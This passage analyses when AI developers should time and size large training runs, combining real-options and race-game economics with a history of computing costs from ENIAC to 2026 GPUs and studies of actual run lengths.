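Capacity may be an even tighter limit for the largest runs. A developer that wants 100,000 chips for three months might find a provider, but hardly anyone could supply 3 million chips for three days. A provider that built such a cluster would need customers for the rest of the year, so it would have good reason to insist on a long contract. A developer that signs one is in much the same position as a developer that buys its chips.

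Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to renters who need only a small fraction of the available capacity. They thought renting was probably more common than buying in machine learning, but did not study it in depth because they were interested in the largest models, which companies such as Google and Meta usually trained on their own hardware. Renting and reuse both favor a later start and a shorter run, so neither undermines 1/g as an upper bound.

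### When computation gets more expensive

Hardware is a reason to wait only if its price is falling. Frenkel, who applied the waiting argument to molecular simulation, warned that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. Prices can also rise temporarily when demand exceeds supply, even as chip designs improve. In the rule for chip generations, k is then less than 1 and the longest worthwhile wait is negative. If nothing else is improving, a developer should start at once, whether it has a fixed job or a fixed deadline.

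Better methods can still justify a wait. Suppose that computing speed becomes 20% more expensive each year while methods improve 3x. The continuous rates are −0.18 and 1.10:

optimal run length = 1 ÷ (1.10 − 0.18) ≈ 13 months

The price would have to triple every year to cancel the benefit of better methods. A developer that expects a smaller rise could buy its chips now and start the main run later, if it has other work for the chips until then.

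### The option to wait

Waiting can also be worthwhile when the developer expects no improvement. Pindyck shows this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, starting immediately. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, its expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen, in which case the factory would be worth $1,650 and make a profit of $850. After accounting for the even odds of a rise and a year's interest, that profit is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more, even though the firm gives up a year of sales and the expected price stays at $100.

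The firm gains by waiting because it avoids spending $800 on a factory that might turn out to be worth $550. Waiting helps only if the firm can delay the investment and could not undo it later. It also loses the firm a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, that loss would matter more than the risk, and the firm should build now.

A developer buying a cluster faces a similar choice if it is unsure whether customers will pay for the finished model. Sevilla and colleagues noted that uncertainty favors shorter runs, and Pindyck's example suggests that it also favors committing the money later. Long construction times strengthen this effect in a model by Pindyck and Majd, where a firm should demand a higher expected value before starting a project that takes longer, because more can change before it is finished.

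A buyer can sometimes make later upgrades cheaper by spending slightly more at the start. The astronomers' cluster in *Computational Asteroseismology* cost about $25,000. If its builders had spent a few hundred dollars more on faster motherboards, they could have nearly tripled the machine's speed three years later by buying only new processors.

### Rivals

The option to wait is worth less if a competitor can take the market first. Suppose two developers can each afford one six-month run, and each can start it today or in six months. If chips improve 1.35x a year and methods 3x, waiting doubles the effective compute. Customers will spend $2 billion in total if both developers wait, but only $1.4 billion if both start today, because the models will be worse. Developers that release their models at the same time split the money equally. If only one starts today, it has six months to sign up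 customers before the other releases a better model, so it makes $1.2 billion and the other makes $0.5 billion.

| | B waits | B starts today |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: $1.0 billion, B: $1.0 billion | A: $0.5 billion, B: $1.2 billion |
| A starts today | A: $1.2 billion, B: $0.5 billion | A: $0.7 billion, B: $0.7 billion |

Whatever B does, A makes $0.2 billion more by starting today, even though it gives up half its effective compute. The same is true for B. So both start today and make $0.7 billion each, when they could have made $1 billion each if both had waited.

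The result depends on how much each developer would make. If the first developer to publish made less than $1 billion, neither would have a reason to start early while the other waited. If the later developer made $0.8 billion, it would do better to let the other go first than to start at the same time.

Hoppe describes economic models with both kinds of outcome. In one, by Fudenberg and Tirole, two firms can adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, much as chips do, and neither can commit to a date. If one firm plans to adopt on the best date for a leader, the other gains by adopting slightly earlier, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. This continues until adopting first is no more profitable than adopting second.

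Hoppe's own model adds the possibility that the technology turns out to be worthless. The second firm learns whether it is by watching the first, so if success is unlikely enough, each firm would rather let the other try first. A slightly lower chance of success can therefore make both firms better off, because it stops them from rushing. AI developers may be in this position when a rival's published model shows them which methods work.

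The evidence Hoppe collects is mixed, and none of it is about AI. Some American newspapers adopted offset printing early to get ahead of a rival. Between 1964 and 1967, a newspaper whose only local competitor had closed was less likely to adopt it. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that the order of adoption mattered. Across 50 product markets, almost half of the pioneers did not survive, and later entrants were on average more successful. A developer that starts early to be first may therefore be paying for an advantage that does not last.

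People race for prestige as well as money. Frenkel describes scientists who run the largest simulation yet to impress their peers, though such records are soon broken and usually have little scientific impact.

Sevilla and colleagues take rivals into account. They picture many developers starting at different times, so that the developer with the most computation in any quarter is the one whose run came closest to the optimal length. But this assumes that the model with the most computation wins. In the example above, a developer that starts today while its rival waits has half as much effective compute as the rival but makes more than twice as much money.

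Competition of this kind brings the deadline forward, so the run starts earlier. The run is also shorter if the deadline was already close, and it is never longer than 1/g.

### What an early run teaches

A developer that waits can find out what chips will cost and what other researchers publish, but not whether its own cluster will work reliably or its training methods will hold up at a larger scale. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) separates these two kinds of uncertainty. The prices of materials and labor change regardless of what the firm does, so uncertainty about them is a reason to wait. But the firm learns how much time, effort and material a project needs only by carrying it out, so this technical uncertainty can be a reason to begin.

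A variation on the widget factory shows why. Suppose the factory costs $1,200 and the firm must build it this year or never. The expected revenue is worth only $1,100, so the firm should not build. But suppose it could pay $50 to find out first whether the price will rise. If the price will rise, the factory is worth $1,600, so the firm builds it and makes $400 before subtracting the $50. Otherwise it doesn't build and loses only the $50. On average it comes out $150 ahead, so it should pay for the research even though the project as a whole looked unprofitable.

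A small training run can serve the same purpose, and so can the first stage of a cluster. The builders of the astronomers' machine started with two computers, then expanded to a dozen, 32 and finally 64. By the time they bought the last 32, they had learned to pay for better power supplies. None of those ever needed replacing, while a power supply in the first 32 still failed about every two months. If they had waited and bought all 64 at once, they would have had faster processors but might have put the worse power supplies in every computer.

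*Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models firms' choices when new technologies arrive at uncertain times and with uncertain value. A firm that adopts the current technology learns from it and becomes better able to benefit from later ones. It can therefore make sense to buy a generation of equipment even when a better one is likely to follow.

This kind of learning is a reason to start small runs early, while the main run can still come later. It also affects how much a developer should expect to gain by waiting. In the formulas, methods improve simply with time, but some improvements come from the developer's own runs, as they did with OpenAI's Dota 2 system. Suppose a developer's methods improve 3x in a year of experiments but only 2x in a year of waiting for others to publish. If the developer would stop experimenting while it waits, the formula should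 use 2x, and the optimal run length rises from 8.6 months to about 12.

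## The historical record: AI projects and the falling cost of computing

In the models above, a developer considers the falling price of hardware when choosing its start date. The history of computing provides a test of that assumption, because the price of a given computation fell about 80 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2026.

### One large run at the prices of 1946, 2012 and 2026

That figure follows from *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 essay by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Shannon founded information theory, and Anthropic's Claude models share his first name. In 1948 he showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it, the task that language models now learn. The essay estimates the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run on hardware from three dates, but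 does not consider whether anyone had the methods or the data.

The size of the run is a guess. According to a note in Willison (2025), Anthropic told one commentator that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

The table rebuilds the three prices from the essay's inputs.

| Hardware | What the buyer pays | Operations for that money | Needed for 10^26 FLOP | Cost in 2026 dollars |
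|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $487,000 to build and $237,000 for nine years of power | 1.4 × 10^11 | 700 trillion machines | $8.6 × 10^21 |
| Titan, 2012 | $97 million to build and upgrade and $30 million for seven years of power | 1.5 × 10^24 | 67 machines | $12 billion |
| Rented H100s, 2026 | $1.50 per chip-hour | 1.4 × 10^18 | 70 million chip-hours | $105 million |

ENIAC, which the US Army commissioned, was the first programmable general-purpose electronic computer. The calculation assumes that it performed 500 operations a second nonstop for nine years. On that basis, 10^26 operations would have cost about $5.1 × 10^20 in the money of the time, or $8.6 × 10^21 after multiplying by 16.93 for inflation. MIT FutureTech rounds this to $9 × 10^21, about 70 million times the world's current yearly output. Titan was the fastest supercomputer of 2012. Running at a quarter of their peak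 speed of 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, compared with 40% of peak for the H100s, 67 Titans would have needed their whole working lives to do the job. They would have cost $8.5 billion, or about $12 billion after inflation.

Dividing the first cost by the second shows that the cost fell about 719 billion-fold between ENIAC and Titan. The essay's figure of 719 trillion is a thousand times too high. The cost fell another 114-fold between Titan and the H100.

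The cost of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 per year in the 66 years before 2012 and 1.40 per year in the 14 years since, so progress slowed only a little. MIT FutureTech describes the years since 2012 as a time of "minimal efficiency gains", but the total gain in those years is smaller mainly because the period is shorter.

Both rates are rough, because the three speeds refer to different kinds of arithmetic. Brooks, a roboticist, cites a 1949 book that counted ENIAC's 500 operations as multiplications of two ten-digit numbers. Supercomputer operators usually quote speeds for 64-bit numbers. The H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles about 15 times as fast as 64-bit ones. For 64-bit work the price has therefore fallen only about 8-fold since Titan. Training a neural network rarely needs 64 bits, so the larger fall is more relevant to AI, but some of it came from developers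 learning to manage with less precision. (A smaller bias goes the other way. The H100 price includes the rental company's margin, while the Titan price is what the machine cost its owner.)

If the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run fell smoothly from $12 billion in 2012 to $105 million in 2026, it was about $800 million in 2020, which the largest technology companies could afford. Yet Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used up only about $4 million worth of hardware in 2020, including all experiments, to develop GPT-3, then the largest language model. Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, came almost five years after GPT-3.

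In 2020, supply was an obstacle as well as price. The job would have needed about 250,000 of Nvidia's V100s, the chips used to train GPT-3, for three months, and probably no one could have bought that many at once.

### Whether hardware held AI back

MIT FutureTech argues in an essay that hardware efficiency was the main constraint on AI for most of the past 70 years, and that hardware became efficient enough only around 2012 for developers to make up the shortfall by spending more. To support this, the essay compares growth in hardware efficiency with growth in investment, which it estimates at 1.5x a year until 2012 and 4.3x a year since.

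Those two numbers appear to be growth rates for computation, which include the effect of cheaper hardware. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how much computation it took to train each of 123 milestone AI systems. Training computation doubled about every 21 months before 2010 (1.5x a year) and every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022 (4.3x a year).

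The essay's two errors affect its argument in opposite directions. With the printed figure of 719 trillion, hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment before 2012. With the correct figure of 719 billion, it grew only 1.7 times as much, and the contrast nearly disappears. But if 1.5x a year was the growth in computation rather than investment, and hardware became 1.51x cheaper each year, spending per project did not grow. Cheaper hardware then accounts for all the growth in computation before 2012, as MIT FutureTech claims. After 2012, dividing the 4.3x annual growth in computation by the 1.40x annual improvement in hardware leaves spending growth of about 3.1x a year.

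Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) also estimates that training costs grew 3.1x a year, based on 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. It used a separate series of chip prices, but its estimates of computation come largely from the same dataset. The trend before 2010 is less certain because Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had only 19 systems from that period.

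So the essay is probably right about where the growth in computation came from. It is less clear that more computation would have been enough, because the methods and data of the time were also much worse. According to an estimate quoted earlier, the computation that language models needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a 10^26 FLOP model of 2023 with the methods of 2012 would have taken about 50,000 times as much computation, which would have cost $600 trillion on Titans instead of $12 billion.

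MIT FutureTech replies that many of the essential ideas were decades old, and only the machines to run them were missing. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing networks with many layers by 1962. Several people discovered backpropagation, the standard procedure for training such networks, before it became widely used in the 1980s. Faster computers would have shown researchers sooner which ideas worked, and good results would have attracted people and money. The essay cites Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that the limited speed of serial computers kept neural networks small.

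The supply of data also depended on cheap computers. In 1988 IBM built Candide, a statistical translation system, from the digitized proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were just large enough. Collecting far more text required the internet, which in turn required hundreds of millions of people with cheap computers.

This is convincing for backpropagation, which researchers had but could not exploit, but less so for the transformer, which nobody had proposed before 2017. Still, the transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with the size of the training run, so researchers with small computers might not have noticed how good it was. Cheaper chips alone would not have produced the data, because, as the essay concedes, people also had to spend an enormous number of hours writing what is on the internet.

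Price may also be too simple a measure of the hardware that researchers lacked. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often win because they suit the machines of their time. Ordinary processors work through instructions largely in sequence and keep fetching data from memory, which makes them poor at the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Graphics processors, built for video games and films, are better suited to this work because they do many simple operations at once. Researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s. Someone in 1990 who waited for ordinary processors to get cheaper would have been waiting for hardware poorly suited to neural networks.

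If MIT FutureTech is right that the price of hardware was the main constraint on AI in the past, it could become so again. By the essay's calculation, spending on training would exceed the world's output by 2040 if it kept growing at current rates. If AI does not earn enough to sustain that growth, developers will have to slow down and rely more on chips getting cheaper.

### Thirty years at one speed

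Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a much earlier version of the argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He claimed that AI programs improve as quickly as researchers get access to faster hardware. The paper appeared in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In his own field, computer vision, a program running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and one running at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text relied at 10 MIPS on shapes that programmers had described by hand, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

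Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. They cost tens of millions of dollars, and physicists needed them for calculations that no cheaper machine could do. He saw little reason to use one to imitate a single person when millions of people were available. He thought AI researchers would have to wait until such computing power was cheap.

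In the second half of the paper, he described how long they had already waited. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a supercomputer of 1998 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
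| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

As the price of computing fell, AI researchers bought cheaper computers and more of them, mainly because their funding was limited. The launch of Sputnik had sustained American funding through the 1960s, but support for military research fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories got through the 1970s on aging machines. In the 1980s there were more research groups, so each had only modest sums for computers.

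Some researchers also thought they had enough computing power. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, considered existing computers sufficient for human-level AI and joked that the field was short of two Newtons and three Einsteins.

After 1990 computers could hardly get any cheaper, so as hardware improved, buyers got faster machines instead. The computing power available to an AI program then doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

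This account does not fit easily with the data of Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. At their rate for the period before 2010, the computation in milestone systems would have grown about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. The mismatch may be partly because milestone systems came from teams with unusually good access to computers, while Moravec described the ordinary researcher. A trend fitted to 19 systems over almost six decades could also hide a long pause.

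The economist Robin Hanson noticed the same ambiguity in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), and asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one anybody had. If progress depended on the typical computer, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100 MIPS workstation, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Workstations at the same price become powerful enough in year 20. If the funders instead keep only ten researchers and give each a supercomputer with 100 times the power, the hardware is powerful enough in year 14. But ten people would have to make in 14 years the discoveries that a thousand would otherwise make in 20, and he did not believe they could.

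Hanson pointed out that if adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the model would also imply that the best plan was to stop all research, wait until the hardware was cheap enough, and hire millions of researchers that day. Moravec thought progress needed luck and a lot of trial and error, so many people had to be working in the meantime.

He did accept the case for waiting for cheaper hardware. When another commentator asked why nobody would invest $20 million in a supercomputer for AI, he replied that such a project would need hundreds of millions, and that few people thought it would pay off. He preferred to work patiently toward AI around 2020 rather than campaign for a crash program that might bring it a few years sooner. He reasoned that computing power grows only in proportion to spending, but exponentially with time. If computing power per dollar doubles every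 year, a tenfold budget gains only 3.3 years. At the rate since 2012, 1.40x a year, it gains almost seven. A crash program is therefore more attractive when hardware improves more slowly.

Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen favorable examples. Many AI researchers avoided vision, speech and chess because they obviously needed a lot of computing. Those researchers worked on problems such as common-sense reasoning, where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Language models have since made large gains on such problems too, which favors Moravec. But the models acquired much of the knowledge from text that people wrote, so Hanson's colleagues were right that it was missing.

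Moravec's prediction about supercomputers held for about 15 years. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found that in late 2015 companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much computation as the existing trend implied. These companies did not wait for the machines to cost less than a human worker, which was Moravec's condition for widespread use. He had already described exceptions of this kind in oil companies and intelligence agencies, which had always run AI programs on the largest computers because the results were worth the expense.

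### Special machines and general ones

Researchers who could not afford a supercomputer sometimes tried to build a cheap one for a single purpose. Moravec told Hanson that this wasted a lot of effort. Robotics groups typically needed about five years to get a special vision computer and its software working, and by then they could buy an equally powerful ordinary computer cheaply.

If general-purpose computers double in speed every 18 months, they become ten times as fast in five years. A special-purpose machine that takes five years to build must therefore be designed to run ten times as fast as today's general-purpose computers just to match those available when it is finished. If speed doubles every year, as Moravec reported for the late 1990s, the machine must be designed to run 32 times as fast.

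The Connection Machine, which Thinking Machines introduced in the 1980s, is the best-documented case. Several AI laboratories received a version with 4,096 small processors. Moravec spent part of a sabbatical in 1992 trying to run his robot-mapping program on one. He tried half a dozen approaches but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop workstation, because the processors took too long to exchange data. Hooker writes that Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its military research funding ran out. She describes a similar end for several neural-network chips of the 1990s, which had no consumer market to pay for new versions.

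A special-purpose machine can still succeed if its advantage is large enough. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had a general-purpose speed of about 1,000 MIPS, but its custom chips made it as good at chess as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, by Moravec's estimate. Even if their speed doubled every year, general-purpose computers would need more than 11 years to make up a 3,000-fold difference.

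Graphics processors avoided the problem in another way. Video game players paid for each new generation, so AI researchers could buy specialized hardware at a mass-market price.

The required advantage has also become smaller. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. If other hardware improves by 1.40x a year, a chip that takes three years to develop needs to be only 2.7 times as good as the hardware available when development starts. This helps explain why Google could justify designing its own AI chips, starting with one in 2015.

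### Seven projects

The table compares seven well-known projects up to 2020. Few teams have published their start dates, so several of those dates are approximate.

| Project | Start | Hardware | Result | Known cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982 | Logic machines developed during the project | Ended in 1992, short of its goals | More than ¥50 billion | Overtaken by cheaper general computers |
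| Deep Blue | About 1987, as Deep Thought | Custom chess chips of the 1990s | Beat the world chess champion in 1997 | Not public | Paid to be early |
| Google's cat-recognition network | About 2011 | 16,000 ordinary processor cores | Published in 2012 | Not public | Paid to be early, then overtaken within a year |
| Repetition of Google's network | 2012 or 2013 | A few servers with graphics processors | Published in 2013 | Not public | Used hardware that was already cheap |
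| AlexNet | By 2012 | Two graphics cards released in 2010 | Won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 | About $1,000 for the cards | Used hardware that was already cheap |
| AlphaGo | About 2014 | Graphics processors, and Google's 2015 chip for later matches | Beat a leading Go professional in 2016 | Not public | Paid to be early |
| GPT-3 | Not public | V100s, released in 2017 | Published in 2020 | About $4 million of hardware use | Paid to be early |

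There is no public account of any of these teams postponing its project until hardware got cheaper, but this is only weak evidence that nobody waits, because a team that decides against starting has nothing to publish. The list also consists mostly of projects that people remember because they succeeded, so teams that paid to be early and got nothing for it are surely underrepresented. "Paid to be early" describes what happened and doesn't imply that any team intended it.

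The Fifth Generation project was a Japanese government program to build computers for logical reasoning. Over its ten years, general-purpose computers became about 60 times cheaper for their speed, at the long-run rate of 1.51x a year. But better timing would probably not have made the project succeed. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, in the commentary on Moravec's paper, recalled that its planners emphasized how many logical inferences their machines would make per second, and that little came of it. They had also chosen a method that the field later largely abandoned.

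The Japanese project may have had its main effect on timing in the United States, where fear of it helped persuade Congress to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military research program of the 1980s. The essayist Gwern, reviewing a history of the program, concludes that its expert systems and autonomous robots failed because the problems were hard or needed more computing power than existed. Rivalry brought these projects forward before the hardware was ready, as in the race models above.

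Chess projects had sponsors who valued an early win. Computer companies had supported chess programs since about 1960 because the winners earned them publicity. Supercomputer makers let chess programs use some machines for testing before shipping them to nuclear weapons laboratories. IBM funded Deep Blue itself, and it would have lost the publicity if it had waited for general-purpose computers to catch up.

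Google's network learned to recognize cats, among other things, on 16,000 processor cores. A team that repeated the work a year later used, by Hooker's count, two processor cores and four graphics processors, though that probably describes only one of the few servers the team used. Hardware got only about 1.4 times cheaper that year, so falling prices cannot explain the difference. The second team used a kind of chip better suited to the job. Suitable graphics processors had been on sale for years, so Google could have done the work when it did without most of its hardware.

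Developers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two consumer graphics cards that were then about two years old. Researchers who had used such processors earlier had lacked a large enough set of labeled images, and ImageNet, the collection used in the 2012 contest, appeared only in 2009. Data seem to have been the last requirement to be met, which is evidence against treating hardware as the only constraint.

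The Google subsidiary DeepMind paid a high price for an early result with AlphaGo. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues cite. If prices fell by a factor of 1.40 a year, DeepMind paid about 2.4 times as much for each operation as OpenAI did. AlphaGo's successors also distort the later cost trend. In Epoch AI's 2023 estimates, the cost of large-scale systems grew by only about 1.6x a year from late 2015, half the rate for all systems, partly because these early runs were so expensive.

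OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, the same month that Nvidia announced the successor to the V100, the chip used to train it. If price-performance improved by 1.35x a year, waiting another year would have saved about a quarter of the $4 million hardware cost, or $1 million, but OpenAI would have had to keep paying its researchers during that year. Cottier and colleagues found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3 and three other large models. The prospect of cheaper hardware therefore gave OpenAI little reason to wait, even though its chips belonged to a generation released three years earlier.

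## What records of real training runs show

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a three-year-old chip design, which was not unusual. Records of other training runs suggest that developers rarely choose start dates the way the timing models assume. Even so, their runs have mostly stayed within the models' limits.

### A test on 95 runs

In 2023 a student mentored by Epoch AI researchers tested the fixed-deadline model on past runs. The study, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, began with 746 runs from Epoch's datasets. Most of the analysis used only 95 of them, mainly because the datasets rarely recorded how long a run lasted.

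If developers delayed their runs to get better chips, most of them would be using recent chips when they started. But the average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years old and gave about half as much computing speed per dollar as the best hardware available. The two figures agree with each other, since growth of 1.35x a year comes to a factor of 2.1 over 2.54 years. Larger projects did no better. The average age was 2.53 years for runs of more than 100 hours and 3 years for runs of more than 10^20 FLOP. (Because Epoch's data give publication dates, the chips were probably somewhat newer when the runs began.)

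The model also implies a trade-off between run length and hardware quality. If two runs end on the same day, the longer one started earlier, when chips were worse. The student looked for this pattern within each year and found it only in 2016, which had four runs. It did not appear in the data as a whole. Its absence is weak evidence against the model, because on a smooth trend a developer who starts three months earlier gets only about 7% less price-performance, which would be hard to detect among chips whose ages differ by years.

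Run length was closely related to computation per dollar, explaining about 85% of its variation among the longer runs and 86% among the larger ones. Much of this relationship results from how cost was calculated. The study counted the full purchase price of the chips as each run's cost, so a run that used the same chips for ten times as long got ten times as much computation per dollar.

Still, the result shows that most developers were far from maximizing computation per dollar. The study put the optimal run length at 9.96 months when chips and methods both improve. A 100-hour run gets about 4% of the effective compute that the same money could have bought by the same deadline, according to the formula given earlier for runs of other lengths. Few developers would accept such a loss if they had bought the chips for a single run, so most presumably had other uses for the hardware.

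The student also wrote to many AI researchers to ask how they decided. Many did not answer, and many of those who did said they could not reveal the information. The most useful replies came from the people associated with EleutherAI mentioned earlier, who said that neither they nor other researchers planned around future chips. They believed that OpenAI had changed the hardware for GPT-4 partway through training, which made the run longer. They added that a developer may also prolong a run to adopt a method that appeared after it began, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Their account of GPT-4 was secondhand, and EleutherAI's own models are small compared with those of the largest companies.

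The data end in early 2023, and most of the runs were small. The study's threshold for a large run, 10^20 FLOP, is one five-millionth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The study also lacked purchase prices for Google's chips, so its findings about price-performance leave out the runs on those chips.

### Why the limits can hold anyway

The student was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen their run lengths, and 85% confident that it would not in future. Yet the longest run in the data, from 2019, lasted six months (4,320 hours). That is within every limit the study tested except the shortest, 5.4 months, which applies to a developer whose chips, methods and budget all improve and who cannot add chips during the run. For that developer, a six-month run is 11% longer than the optimum and gives up less than 1% of the effective compute.

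The limits can hold even if developers do not maximize computation per dollar. If a run would exceed the optimal length, starting it later is better even for a developer that cares only about the finished model. A developer that wants to publish early or free its chips for other work will stop sooner still. A developer that never thinks about future chips will also stop sooner if it is impatient for any other reason.

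An Epoch researcher gave one such reason in a comment on the study. As far as the researcher knew, developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to be roughly binding while chips and methods kept improving at recent rates.

By the same reasoning, short runs are only weak evidence for the model. A six-month maximum is consistent with a limit of 10 months, but also with a limit of 20 months derived another way. The student made a cruder forecast from the data alone. If each year's longest run kept getting longer on the existing trend, the longest in 2030 would last about 6.6 months.

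### How fast runs are getting longer

Two years later, in 2025, Epoch AI examined only the largest language models. It covered 38 models published since 2020 that had been among the five largest by training computation and had an estimated training time. Run length grew by 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). If that continued, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

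The date also depends on which limit applies. For a developer that can add chips during a run but not new methods, the limit calculated earlier is 6.6 months, which runs would have reached in the summer of 2026 on the same trend. If methods improve by only 2.23x a year, the limit is 11 months, which runs would reach in early 2028.

Once training runs stop getting longer, training computation can grow only as fast as the computing power that developers use at one time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training computation for frontier models grew by 4.8x a year, and estimates that it would have grown by 3.2x (90% interval 2.3x to 4.3x) if every run had lasted equally long. The second figure is based on only 19 models. At that slower rate, a tenfold increase would take two years instead of a year and a half.

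Developers could make up for this by adding chips faster, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by about 2.3x a year since 2019. The 100,000 H100s behind Grok 3 amounted to roughly 2.5% of that total at the end of 2024. If frontier runs kept growing by 4.8x a year without getting longer, the share needed for a single run would double every year and reach 100% in about five years.

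A developer can also combine several clusters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train that model on more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough computing power.

### Run lengths in 2026

If the trend had continued, a frontier model published in September 2026 would have taken about seven months to train. The only full duration reported for a large 2026 run is 90 to 120 days, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Infobae, *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs*, 2026). OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September and said it came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

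Infobae names no source for the duration and uses it to estimate what the run cost, so the figure may be an assumption. It is plausible, however, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained about two years earlier, took 90 to 165 days. If Infobae is right, OpenAI's largest runs did not get longer in those two years. If run lengths grew 1.4x a year from Astra's, they would not reach 8.6 months until 2029.

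The one other clue about Astra is a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about OpenAI's models, quotes him as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was training what he hoped would be the world's best model at its site in Abilene, Texas. He did not name the model. If he meant Astra, its training began at least 25 weeks before its release, which would fit a four-month run followed by two months of testing, or a longer run. But he may have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also trained at Abilene.

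The reported duration also allows a rough estimate of how much computation Astra's training used. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would complete about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days or 10^27 FLOP in 120 days. That is up to twice as much as Grok 4 used, whereas growth of 5x a year since Grok 4 would have led to a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Training computation may therefore have grown more slowly than the trend, partly because runs did not get longer, but this is uncertain because the duration is unconfirmed.

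More chips could soon matter much more than longer runs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next", according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. Quadrupling the number of chips would increase computation about as much as making runs 1.4 times longer each year for four years.

The end of a training run is also becoming harder to date. The French company Mistral released a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and then continued training it with reinforcement learning for three weeks, according to Lautier in *Mistral Large 4*. Over those weeks, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of carrying out tasks by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%. An analyst who counted back from the preview would wrongly assume that training had already finished.

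### How long developers keep using a chip

The length of a training run is a poor guide to the age of its hardware. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when published. For the five designs from the V100 onward that had apparently gone out of use, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for seven older designs was 2.6 years.

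If the computing speed a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year, it is about 3.2 times as high after 3.9 years. A developer that had to buy chips for each run would be unlikely to choose chips that old, but one that already owns them can reasonably keep using them as long as a run is worth more than the electricity, the upkeep and the other work the chips could be used for.

These figures are for the last model trained on each chip, so the typical hardware age is lower. The lifespans are also too long because they are based on publication dates. Epoch thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model the following February. Its H100s were about 1.6 years old when training started and about 2.3 years old when the model was released. A lifespan of 3.9 years could therefore mean that the last run on a chip began when the chip was a little over three years old.

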